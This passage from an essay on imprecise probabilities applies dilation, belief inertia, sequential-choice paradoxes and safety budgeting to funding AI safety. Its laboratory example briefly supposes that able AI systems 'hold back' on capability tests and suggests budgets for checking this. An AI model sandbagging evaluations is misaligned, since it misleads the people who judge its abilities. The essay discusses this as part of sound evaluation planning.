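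Savage also limited the theory to what he called small worlds, in which a person can list every relevant state and the result of every action in each. Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that transparent card experiments come close to this, which may be why their most consistent participants were mostly neutral toward ambiguity. They see no conflict with reports of stronger aversion in less transparent settings. H is not a small-world problem, since nobody can list all the ways it might occur, so neutrality about cards is weak evidence that a funder should be neutral about H.

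## Can new evidence make a forecast less precise?

A funder who dislikes acting on unknown probabilities can try to gather more evidence before deciding, and laboratories test their models for this reason. But when a forecast is a credal set, a test can widen the range of probabilities for an event whatever the result. Statisticians call this dilation. It is surprising because one would expect each result to narrow the range or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

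### A test that blurs a clear forecast

Suppose a laboratory has two AI systems and knows that exactly one of them can achieve a certain feat. It tosses a fair coin to choose one for testing. Let A be the event that the chosen system is the able one, which has probability 0.5. The test gives the wrong result with probability *u*, because able systems sometimes hold back and weak ones have sometimes seen the answers. The laboratory knows only that *u* is between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same for both systems, so whether the result is wrong is independent of A.

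The credal set has one member for each value of *u*. By the usual rule of conditional probability,

*p*(A | pass) = 0.5(1 − *u*) / [0.5(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u*] = 1 − *u*,

and in the same way *p*(A | fail) = *u*.

| Chance of a misreading | Probability of A before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before the test, every member gives A exactly 0.5. Afterwards the range is 0.1 to 0.9, whether the system passed or failed.

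Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of this effect in 1993. In its strict form, a test dilates A if, for every possible result *r*,

lower *P*(A | *r*) < lower *P*(A) ≤ upper *P*(A) < upper *P*(A | *r*).

A range can also widen without dilation. In the hacking test described earlier, a pass widened the range for H but a failure narrowed it, and a pass raised the probability of H for every member. In the laboratory example, a pass raises the probability for some members and lowers it for others.

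Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, give an example with the same numbers. They measure the members' overall disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities that any two members give to the same event. In the laboratory's case, that gap is 0.8 before the test, when the members disagree about whether the test will misread the system. After the result, their disagreement about the test extends to A as well, but the largest gap is still 0.8.

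### Knowing in advance that the range will widen

The philosopher Roger White considers dilation absurd. In his example, someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes either the claim or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin. They write the other on the tails side, paint over the coin's markings and toss it. It lands with the claim facing up, so the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Since you have no idea whether the claim is true, your credal set includes every probability for it, and your probability for heads goes from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands facing up.

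White's first objection is that an obscure claim seems like it should give you no information about a fair coin. The second is that you knew before the toss that you would end up with the range from 0 to 1. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, your credence now should match the credence you expect to have once you know more. If the laboratory's forecaster knows that their better-informed future self will say "0.1 to 0.9", they should apparently say so today. But then they would decline to give a probability of 0.5 to the toss of a fair coin.

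Precise forecasters avoid this conflict. A forecaster who puts the chance of a misreading at 0.2 will move their forecast to 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail, which average 0.5. A forecaster who puts that chance at 0.5 will ignore the result.

### Why the result matters to the forecast

The complaint about irrelevance is easier to answer. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler) explains that dilation can happen only if the credal set allows some dependence between the evidence and the event. In the laboratory, a pass is evidence for A if the test is usually right and evidence against A if it is usually wrong. If the result were independent of A under every member of the set, none of the probabilities for A would change. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives exceptions to some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more exact conditions, but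 this simpler point follows from the definition of independence.

Dilation is sometimes clearly the right response. The two safeguards described earlier each have a 0.5 chance of failing, and nobody has tested them together. If the first one fails, the second might be certain to fail too, because the same trick defeats both, or it might be certain to hold. The forecast that the second will fail therefore widens from 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the first one holds. An engineer who still said 0.5 would be assuming that the failures are independent, which nobody has checked.

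James Joyce answers the complaint about reflection by pointing out that the forecaster does not know in advance what they will believe. The ranges after a pass and after a fail look identical, but the beliefs behind them are opposites. If the forecaster later learns that the test misreads only 10% of systems, their probability for A will become 0.9 if the system passed and 0.1 if it failed. Each member also satisfies the reflection principle, since 1 − *u* and *u* average 0.5. The principle seems to fail only if we treat the range as the whole belief.

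This reply explains dilation but does not prevent it, and some people find it incomplete. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern still feel that knowing you will have no view about A is a reason to have no view now, even if you don't know what else you will believe.

Fischer (2025) offers another explanation in *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*. On this account, your beliefs at any moment depend on a basic starting set and all the evidence you have then, not on your earlier beliefs plus new evidence. The coin alone supports 0.5, while the coin and a pass together support 0.1 to 0.9. This makes the change look less like a loss, but the ranges stay the same and the funder must still decide whether to look at the result.

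Dilation shows that a narrow range can rest on little evidence. The forecaster's 0.5 came from the symmetry of the coin, and they knew more about the chosen system after the test result widened their range. A funder who rewarded forecasters only for narrow ranges would reward them for refusing to read the test result.

### The price of preventing it

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* considers two ways to avoid the effect: changing how people update their credal sets, and restricting which sets they may hold. The philosopher Henry Kyburg took the first approach by always using the most precise estimate available. In the laboratory, that would mean keeping the coin's probability of 0.5 and ignoring the test, even though the test may be 90% reliable.

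The second route works if the forecaster can rule out that the test is wrong more often than it is right. If *u* ranges only from 0.1 to 0.4, the range for A is 0.6 to 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 to 0.4 after a fail, so neither result causes dilation. This is a good solution if the forecaster has evidence about the test. Without such evidence, they would be claiming to know something just to avoid dilation.

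Pedersen and Wheeler propose a different way to restrict the set for cases like White's. They agree with Joyce that the toss and the announcement are dependent, but they think you can consistently treat the announcement as irrelevant to your estimate and stay at 0.5. They support this by pointing out that if you bet on heads or tails according to the toss of another fair coin, you will break even on average, however the evidence is biased. This is a safe way to bet, but 0.5 is less convincing as a belief about the laboratory's system, because if misreadings are independent of A and *u* might be 0.1, then the probability of A after a pass might be 0.9.

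Giving up numerical probabilities would not prevent the problem either. Eva and Stern assume only that people can sometimes say whether they are more confident in one claim than another, or equally confident in both. Their argument uses two coins, but it also applies to the laboratory. The forecaster is equally confident that the system is able and that it is weak, but cannot compare her confidence that the test is right with her confidence that it is wrong.

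1. A pass means either that the system is able and the test is right, or that the system is weak and the test is wrong. To stay equally confident about A after a pass, the forecaster must already have been equally confident in these two combinations.
2. Adding the case "able, and the test is wrong" to both sides gives equal confidence in "able" and "the test is wrong".
3. Adding the case "weak, and the test is right" to both sides instead gives equal confidence in "the test is right" and "weak".
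4. The forecaster is equally confident in "able" and "weak", so they must be equally confident that the test is right and that it is wrong. But they started out unable to compare these.

So the forecaster has to lose their opinion about A. Eva and Stern conclude that we must give up one of three principles: matching our confidence to known chances, declining to compare claims when we have no evidence about them, or always deferring to our better-informed future selves. They don't choose one, but they observe that overruling a future self who has an opinion seems worse than having an opinion when your future self has none. Weakening the third principle therefore looks like the least bad option, especially since Joyce's reply gives a reason to do so.

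### Paying not to know

Dilation is harder to accept when it affects choices. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value with precise credences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. They can choose the best option for each result, which on average does at least as well as choosing one option for all results. This is why seeing next year's hacking test before deciding could not have a negative value for Ana or Ben. It was worth up to 1.2 units to Ana and nothing to Ben.

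The theorem fails for some people with credal sets. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns that hold ten marbles each, where ten of the twenty marbles are black. A coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from, and you can take a bet that wins 3 units on black and loses 1 on white. If you don't know which urn it is, black has a probability of 0.5 and the bet is worth 1 unit. If you learn which urn it is, the probability dilates to the range from 0 to 1, because that urn could hold any number of the black marbles. The bet could then be worth anything from −1 to 3, and someone who follows the maxmin rule would turn it down. Because they can foresee this, they would pay up to 1 unit not to learn which urn it is.

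The same thing can happen with a safety decision. Suppose the laboratory's system will cause a loss of 10 units if it is able, and a safeguard costing 7 units would prevent this. Without the test result, the expected loss is 5 units, so a funder would not buy the safeguard. After either result, the probability of A could be as high as 0.9 and the expected loss as high as 9 units, so a maxmin funder would buy it. Seeing the result replaces an expected loss of 5 units with a certain cost of 7, so this funder would pay up to 2 units to avoid seeing it.

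Yet the result is not harmful in itself under any distribution in the credal set. The table gives the expected loss for someone who adopts one of those distributions and chooses accordingly.

| Chance of a misreading | Expected loss without the result | Expected loss with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 |

According to the members, the result is worth between 0 and 1 unit, but under the maxmin rule the funder would give up 2 units to avoid learning it. This is a serious objection to the rule. Minimax regret does better here because the funder would reject the safeguard after either result, and so has no reason to avoid the test.

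Bradley and Steele think paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they don't conclude that everyone must have precise credences. They favour a permissive rule like maximality. They prove that this rule never requires paying to stay ignorant, although it sometimes permits doing so, and they cite earlier work showing that no rule for credal sets can do better. A defender of precise credences can fairly reply that their own theory permits avoiding free evidence only when the evidence is worthless and avoiding it costs nothing.

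A maxmin funder who could commit to a plan before seeing the result would also have no reason to avoid the result, since they could plan to ignore it. Whether they would keep to that plan after seeing the result is a separate problem.

### What to buy with an evaluation budget

When the result of a capability test would be hard to interpret, finding out how often the test gives the wrong result is better than skipping it. The safeguard example shows how a cautious rule could support skipping the test, but that is a fault in the rule. Suppose the laboratory runs the test on systems whose abilities are already known and narrows *u* to between 0.1 and 0.2. The maxmin funder will now buy the safeguard after a pass and reject it after a fail. The expected loss is between 4 and 4.5 units with the test, compared with 5 without it, so a funder who would have given up 2 units to avoid the result will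 now give up as much as 0.5 to see it.

Repeating the test on the same system is a poor substitute. If misreadings on separate attempts are independent, passing a second time widens the range for A from 0.1–0.9 to about 0.01–0.99. Members who trust the test become almost sure that the system is able, and those who distrust it become almost sure that it is weak. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can persist in some statistical models that start from a set of probabilities, even as the data grow without limit.

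Some of the money for evaluations should therefore go towards checking whether models hold back and whether test questions have leaked into their training. These checks have limits, because a more capable system may hold back in ways that the systems used to check the test did not. Good's theorem also applies only when learning the evidence does not change how good or bad the outcomes are. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to tell you how a novel ends. A capability test that produced a working cyberattack would also fail this condition, because someone might steal the attack.

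### A range that never narrows

Dilation makes a range wider, but a different problem, belief inertia, can stop it from changing at all. Suppose that a forecaster knows so little about H that their credal set gives it every probability from 0 to 1. If a test result has a chance *a* of occurring when H is true and *b* when it is false, a member who starts at *x* moves to

*ax* / [*b* + (*a* − *b*)*x*].

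Members that assign a probability of 0 or 1 don't change, and those in between still fill the gap, so the range remains 0 to 1 after any result that could occur under either possibility.

Leaving out only 0 and 1 does not help. In the hacking test, *a* was 0.6 and *b* was 0.15, so a pass multiplies the odds of H by 4. Ten passes on separate tests of the same quality would multiply the odds by about a million, but a member that started at one in 100 million would still be at about 0.01. After any number of passes, some member started low enough that its probability for H is still near 0.

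The statistician Peter Walley accepted this inertia as the natural consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that evidence can still narrow sets that are nearly as wide. A range from 0.01 to 0.99, for example, becomes 0.04 to 0.997 after one pass, and after ten passes every probability in it is above 0.9999. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. The imprecise beta model avoids inertia by limiting how much evidence it takes to move any member of the set. All these repairs limit the starting set, and the choice of limit determines how quickly the forecaster learns.

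The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another approach, which is to drop members who gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Suppose the forecaster drops anyone who gave the results less than a hundredth of the highest probability any member gave them. One pass on the hacking test removes nobody, but ten passes remove everyone who started below about 0.01 and leave the rest above 0.9999. The evidence then determines which members remain, but someone still has to choose the threshold. This approach would not have prevented dilation in the laboratory, where every member put the probability of a pass at 0.5.

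A forecaster could also pick a single number from the range. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, judge a belief by the guesses it permits when someone has to choose between claims. Narrowing a range to one of its members permits no new guesses, so a concern for accuracy gives no reason against it, even without new evidence. Widening a single probability into a range permits new guesses, including some the forecaster currently thinks are less likely to be right. Builes and colleagues therefore allow people to narrow their beliefs at will but not to widen them. Otherwise, someone could go from 0.1 to the full range and then to 0.9 without learning anything. Picking a number ends the inertia, but forecasters who pick 0.001 and 0.9 may need many tests before they agree.

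A funder can often get a usable limit by asking what evidence would change the forecaster's mind. Someone who says ten passes would make H more likely than not must already give H a probability of at least about one in a million. If they say three would be enough, that probability must be at least 1/65, or about 0.015.

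## Do imprecise forecasters contradict their own plans?

Critics of imprecise probabilities argue that people with credal sets often can't keep to their own plans. Such people may abandon a good plan halfway through. For example, a maxmin funder might plan to ignore a test result and then act on it. They may also reach a bad outcome through a series of choices that each seemed acceptable.

### Two bets in a row

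Suppose someone's credal set gives rain tomorrow probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8. In an example from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), a bookmaker offers this person bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The person knows both bets are coming, cares only about money and will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
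|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both gives up $5. A precise forecaster never refuses both, because A is worth taking at any probability below 0.6 and B at any probability above 0.4. But for a forecaster whose range is 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range and not at others. If they consider the bets one at a time, maximality and E-admissibility permit them to refuse A and then B.

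A bookmaker can design such a pair for any range. For H, whose range is 0.02 to 0.30, bet A could lose $40 if H occurs and win $10 otherwise, while bet B could win $45 if H occurs and lose $5 otherwise.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences, and rejects several ways of avoiding the problem. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, but it would be strange if evidence too thin to support a precise probability could support a precise price. Another is to narrow the range to fit one's actions, so that refusing A moves it to 0.6–0.8 and makes B attractive. But refusing A is no more evidence of rain than choosing to wear a rain poncho is.

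The person could also refuse A while planning to take B. Elga objects by describing Sally, who cares only about money. She might consider B after refusing A or without having been offered A. B has the same consequences either way, so Elga thinks having refused A can't make it irrational for her to refuse B.

The argument still has supporters. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Elga's title, relies on it to set aside the worry that unawareness leaves altruists without guidance.

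### Looking ahead

Elga originally counted the maxmin rule among those that allow people to refuse both bets. It does so only if they ignore what comes next. Someone who looks ahead can work backwards from the second bet:

- If they refuse A, they will refuse B too, because its worst case is −$7.50. They will end up with nothing.
- If they take A, whose worst case alone is −$5, they will take B too, because the pair guarantees $5.

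They should therefore take A. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defended the maxmin rule against Elga. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not defeat the rule, but added that the rule can still require people to pay to avoid information, as it did with the safeguard.

Chandler makes a related point about rules in general in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. If it rains, a person who takes only bet A loses $10, but a person who then takes B as well gains $5 overall. The value of A therefore depends on how likely the person is to take B, which Elga's simple calculation leaves out.

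*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) shows how a more permissive rule can take later choices into account. A sequence of choices is acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set. Taking A leads to an acceptable sequence whatever the person does about B, while refusing A might lead to refusing both, which is unacceptable. Under Sud's rule, they should therefore take A. The rule doesn't depend on past choices, so its verdict for Sally is the same in both situations.

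Sud proves that this works for any series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim, but it can fail when a choice has three options. In Sud's example, a game-show contestant picks one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and keeps the total. The prizes depend on a claim whose probability the contestant thinks could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Door | Prize if the claim is true | Prize if it is false |
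|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
| 6 | $2 | $2 |

Each of the last three doors is the best choice at some probability, so the contestant might choose any of them. Door 1 followed by door 5 pays $5 or $9, depending on whether the claim is true, and door 3 followed by door 5 pays $4 or $11. In both cases, these pairs pay less than door 2 followed by door 6, which pays $7 or $12. Door 2 followed by door 4 pays $9 or $6, which is less than the $10 or $9 from doors 3 and 6. Any first choice can therefore lead to a pair of doors that pays less than another pair would have, whether or not the claim is true. Sud concludes that a more elaborate version of Elga's argument survives.

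### What the other replies cost

The philosopher Sarah Moss suggests that people with credal sets act on one member of the set at a time, and that they switch members rarely and not strategically. On this view, someone who refuses A because they are acting on a probability above 0.6 will take B a moment later. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, by contrast, Susanna Rinard holds that there is no fact about whether refusing A is permissible, or about whether refusing B is, but that refusing both is definitely impermissible because it is impermissible on every probability in the set.

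Bradley (2018) points out in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that the rules proposed by Moss, Rinard and Sud can't justify Ellsberg's choices. Suppose someone draws two marbles from Ellsberg's urn, putting the first one back before drawing the second. You bet on red or on blue for the first draw, and on "red or yellow" or "blue or yellow" for the second. Many people would choose red and then "blue or yellow". But if there are fewer than 30 blue marbles, you would do better to change the second bet, and if there are more than 30, you would do better to change the first. No member of the credal set gives this pair of bets a higher expected value than all the alternatives, which is why the rules can't justify preferring it. Someone who thinks the preference is a mistake can accept this result, but the result removes one of the main reasons for using credal sets.

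*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think a rule may permit people to refuse both of Elga's bets as long as it doesn't require them to. They also note that Elga's argument, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

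It is too lenient to permit refusing both bets when the person can see both coming. Taking both is better than refusing both under every probability function in the set, so maximality rules out refusing both if the person compares whole plans. Elga's argument is a good reason to choose between plans, but it supports precise credences only if there is something wrong with keeping to a plan.

### Money pumps

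A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than when they started, even though they found each trade acceptable. Suppose a funder who uses maximality has a contract for the safety programme at 3.9 units. They can't rank the programme at that price against having no programme, so they may cancel. They also can't rank having no programme against paying 4 units for it, so they may then sign a new contract at 4. They end up with the same programme and have lost 0.1 units.

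The funder doesn't have to make these trades. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson still considers such cases an argument for complete preferences. He reasons that an irrational series of trades should include at least one irrational trade, but incomplete preferences permit each one.

Sami Petersen, who works on decision theory and AI safety, answered with a rule that, roughly, a person may carry out a plan only if no other plan available at the start was better. Under this rule, after cancelling the contract at 3.9 units, the funder may do without the programme but may not buy it at 4.

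This rule makes the funder's past choices matter, which is what Elga objected to in Sally's case. But the objection is weaker here, because the rule only narrows the choice among options the funder already considers permissible, so it never makes them do something they now think is worse.

Under maximality, a plan that is permissible at the start remains permissible later, because each probability function in the credal set updates as a precise forecaster's would. If a test result made abandoning the plan better in expectation under every function, and every function had given that result some chance, then a different plan would have been better under every function from the start. Maximality would then have ruled out the original plan.

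### When the maxmin rule reverses a choice

The maxmin rule leaves no gaps in a person's preferences to exploit. Its problem is dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring a plan now but preferring to abandon it at a later step the person foresaw.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Before the draw, a maxmin chooser would rather bet $100 on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone then draws a marble and says that it is not yellow. If *b* of the marbles are blue, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + *b*) and the chance of blue is *b*/(30 + *b*).

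| Blue marbles | "Red or yellow" before | "Blue or yellow" before | Red after the news | Blue after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $67 | $100 | $0 |
| 30 | $67 | $67 | $50 | $50 |
| 60 | $33 | $67 | $33 | $67 |
| Worst case | $33 | $67 | $33 | $0 |

The chooser now prefers red. Before the draw, having fewer blue marbles did not hurt the bet on "blue or yellow", because it meant having more yellow ones. Now that the chooser knows the marble is not yellow, those extra yellow marbles no longer help. If the marble had been yellow, both bets would have won, so the chooser could have predicted that they would never strictly prefer "blue or yellow" after the news.

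Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) how this can cost money. Suppose the chooser can have a bet on "red or yellow" for free. For $1, they can instead have a ticket that pays on yellow and lets them choose between red and blue after hearing whether the marble is yellow. Someone who doesn't foresee the reversal pays the $1, planning to choose blue, but then chooses red and ends up with the "red or yellow" bet they could have had for free.

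### Five repairs

Epstein and Schneider (2003) avoid reversals by restricting the credal set. They require it to be rectangular, which means that you can combine any member's probabilities for what you will learn with any other member's probabilities after learning it, and the result will also be in the set. If *P* and *Q* are members and *E* is something you might learn, the combination gives each outcome *x* within *E* the probability

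*R*(*x*) = *P*(*E*) × *Q*(*x* | *E*).

The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular if you are going to learn whether the marble is yellow. Under one member, none of the marbles is blue, so the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Under another, 60 are blue, so a marble that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being red. Multiplying these two chances gives red a probability of 1/9, although you know it is 1/3.

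*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) proposes enlarging a set of probability functions until it is rectangular. Doing this for the urn widens the probability of red from exactly 1/3 to a range of 1/9 to 1. The worst case for "blue or yellow" falls from $67 to $0, while the worst case for "red or yellow" stays at $33. The chooser now prefers "red or yellow" before the draw and red after the news, so they are consistent. They still prefer red to blue in Ellsberg's first choice, by $11 to $0 in the worst case. A single probability function can explain both preferences, so the Ellsberg pattern disappears.

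The pattern remains if you will learn only whether the marble is red, because the original set is already rectangular for that evidence. The repair therefore depends on knowing what kind of evidence is coming. The enlarged set also stops representing someone's beliefs if they defend it as a list of dangers to guard against rather than a list of probabilities they take seriously.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set but let the update depend on the earlier plan. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's illustration, someone who planned to bet on blue discards the members that would make them change the plan, which are those with fewer than 15 blue marbles. After the news, red and blue both have a worst case of $33, so there is no reason to switch. If yellow had paid nothing, the same person would have planned to bet on red and kept every member. The same starting beliefs and the same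 news would then have led to a different range for blue.

Marciano Siniscalchi's consistent planning keeps both the set and the update unchanged. The chooser predicts what they will prefer at each later step and picks the best plan they will actually carry out. This stops them wasting $1 on the ticket. But they would pay up to $33 not to hear whether the marble is yellow, because the news would turn a bet with a worst case of $67 into one with a worst case of $33.

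The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means making the best plan and then keeping to it. The resolute chooser bets on blue after the news because that was the plan. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders answer that resolute people do better by their own standards. That is a good reason to become resolute, but the maxmin chooser, unlike a follower of Petersen's rule, still has to act against their current preference.

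Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how AI systems could learn and choose using sets of probabilities. Its update keeps track of what the plan would have paid in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. For the urn, each member adds the expected payment from yellow to the value of both bets:

- Blue is worth $100 × (*P*(blue) + *P*(yellow)), which is always $67.
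- Red is worth $100 × (1/3 + *P*(yellow)), which could be as low as $33.

The chooser therefore still prefers blue, and no longer needs willpower to keep to the plan. But they have to remember what they would have won if the marble had been yellow, and let this affect a bet on a marble they know is not yellow.

### Do these costs discredit the rule?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the drawbacks of the repairs count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing an analysis of what it involves. They think people might be comfortable with Ellsberg's choices in a single draw but would be embarrassed by their consequences over time.

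One such consequence is that sunk costs can affect choices. Suppose a maxmin chooser can bet $100 on red or blue, choosing after they hear whether the marble is yellow. They can also pay a fee in advance to win $100 if it is yellow. If the fee is below $33, they pay it and plan to bet on blue. If it is higher, they decline and plan to bet on red. If they keep to their plans, they will bet on blue when the fee was $30 and on red when it was $40, even though by then the fee makes no difference to what either bet can win.

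Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject a comparison between the repairs and precautions against temptation, such as throwing away one's cigarettes. They argue that people can reconsider how they think about uncertainty, whereas a smoker can't reason a craving away. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds because someone offering a bet in real life may be able to influence the odds, and then apply that habit to bets on urns.

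Siniscalchi replied in 2009 that these results reflect trade-offs and are not absurd. Someone who avoids information gives up knowledge to protect a plan, and someone who seems to care about sunk costs stays consistent by no longer choosing on future consequences alone. In the same journal issue, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite argued that rational beliefs need justification as well as consistency, and that satisfying Savage's axioms with an arbitrary probability doesn't provide that justification.

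Siniscalchi is right that none of this shows a contradiction in the maxmin rule. But a funder deciding whether to adopt the rule can count the trade-offs as disadvantages that a precise forecaster avoids. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't discuss incomplete preferences or minimax regret, so their criticism doesn't affect maximality.

### A safety budget with a review

Suppose a laboratory first pays for the capability test described earlier, then decides at a review whether to buy the safeguard, which costs 7 units and prevents a loss of 10. As before, the system has a 0.5 chance of being able to cause the loss, and the test's chance of a misreading, *u*, is between 0.1 and 0.9.

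| Plan made before the test | Expected loss, including cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| Buy only after a pass | 3.5 + 5*u* | 8 |
| Buy only after a fail | 8.5 − 5*u* | 8 |
| Buy after either result | 7 | 7 |

A maxmin funder plans never to buy the safeguard but, as before, wants it after either result. The funder therefore ends up following the last plan in the table, which is 2 units worse than the first under every member of the credal set.

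| Repair | Plan | What happens at the review |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | Buy after either result | The funder buys |
| Plan-dependent update | Never buy | The funder does not buy |
| Consistent planning | Pay up to 2 units to decide without the result | The funder buys if they have seen the result |
| Resolute choice | Never buy | The funder does not buy, despite now preferring to |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Never buy | The funder does not buy |

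All five make the funder consistent, but only three keep the budget on the plan with the lowest worst case. The rectangular set does so badly because it has to include a 0.9 chance, before the test, that the system is able, although the coin toss makes that chance 0.5. The plan-dependent update is odd in another way. To keep to the plan after a pass, the funder has to discard the members under which the test is most reliable (*u* below 0.3). After a fail, they have to discard those under which it is least reliable (*u* above 0.7).

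A funder who uses maximality and chooses between whole plans will rule out buying regardless of the result, because never buying is always 2 units better. The other three plans are permissible, and whichever one the funder picks will still be permissible at the review. If they want the test to affect the decision, for instance, they could choose to buy only after a pass. They should write the plan down, because a review board that considers each result separately could buy after a pass this year and after a fail next year without noticing that it is following the plan that was ruled out.

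The person who chairs the review may not have made the plan, and may feel no obligation to keep to it. A laboratory can make the plan more binding by putting the 7 units in a separate fund with written conditions for releasing them. The conditions should cover only the results that people foresaw. If the test reveals a kind of attack that nobody foresaw, reopening the budget would not be inconsistent, because the funder made the plan without considering that attack.

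## How much should be spent on safety under each approach?

So far, the safety programme has had a fixed price of 4 units, which was worth paying under most of the decision rules. A funder drawing up a budget also needs to know the highest price worth paying, which varies widely from rule to rule.

### The most each funder would pay

As before, the programme is worth buying if its price is less than 50*p* units, where *p* is the probability of H. As *p* goes from 0.02 to 0.30, that limit rises from 1 to 15 units.

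- A funder with a best guess of 0.10 pays up to 50 × 0.10 = 5 units.
- A maxmin funder compares a largest expected loss of 30 units without the programme with *c* + 15 with it, and pays up to 15.
- Under minimax regret, paying has its largest regret, *c* − 1, when *p* is 0.02. Refusing has its largest regret, 15 − *c*, when *p* is 0.30. These are equal at a price of 8 units, so the funder pays up to 8.
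- Maximality requires the funder to buy below 1 unit and to refuse above 15. At any price in between, it permits either.

For the smooth ambiguity model, suppose the funder gives 0.02 a weight of 5/7 and 0.30 a weight of 2/7, which average to 0.10. Let *φ*(*u*) = −exp(−0.1*u*), where *u* is minus the expected loss. The highest acceptable price makes the two options equally good:

(5/7)exp(0.2) + (2/7)exp(3) = exp(0.1*c*) × [(5/7)exp(0.1) + (2/7)exp(1.5)].

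The left side is 6.61 and the bracket is 2.07, so *c* = 10 × ln(6.61/2.07), or about 11.6 units. The 0.1 inside *φ* sets how strongly the funder dislikes ambiguity. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 5.6 units, close to what the best-guess funder pays.

The next table changes the upper probability and keeps the best guess at 0.10. For the smooth model, this means adjusting the weights so that the weighted average of the probabilities is still 0.10.

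| Upper probability of H | Best guess | Minimax regret | Smooth model | Maxmin | Prices at which maximality permits either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 8 | 11.6 | 15 | 1 to 15 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 20 | 1 to 20 |

Each extra 0.01 on the upper probability adds 0.5 units to the maxmin budget and 0.25 to the minimax regret budget. The best-guess budget does not depend on the upper probability, but each extra 0.01 on the best guess also adds 0.5 units to it.

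### Jones's model of a national budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate such a budget for a whole country. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

In the model, people spend a share *x* of their income on safety during a dangerous period, then face a single risk of extinction at the end of it. They choose *x* to maximise

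*u*(1 − *x*) + [1 − *r*(*x*)] × *V*,

where *u* is the utility of what they consume now, *r*(*x*) is the risk that remains and *V* is the discounted value of the rest of their lives. Spending reduces the risk, with diminishing returns:

*r*(*x*) = *r*₀ × [1 − *m* + *m* × exp(−*kx*)].

Here *r*₀ is the risk with no spending, *m* is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and *k* measures how effective the spending is.

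| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

The figure of 180 is $10 million, a value that US agencies use for a life, divided by average consumption of $56,000. People will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, which leaves a *V* of about 122. Since one year's GDP halves the removable risk, *k* is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. Jones also assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/*c*² to someone consuming *c*.

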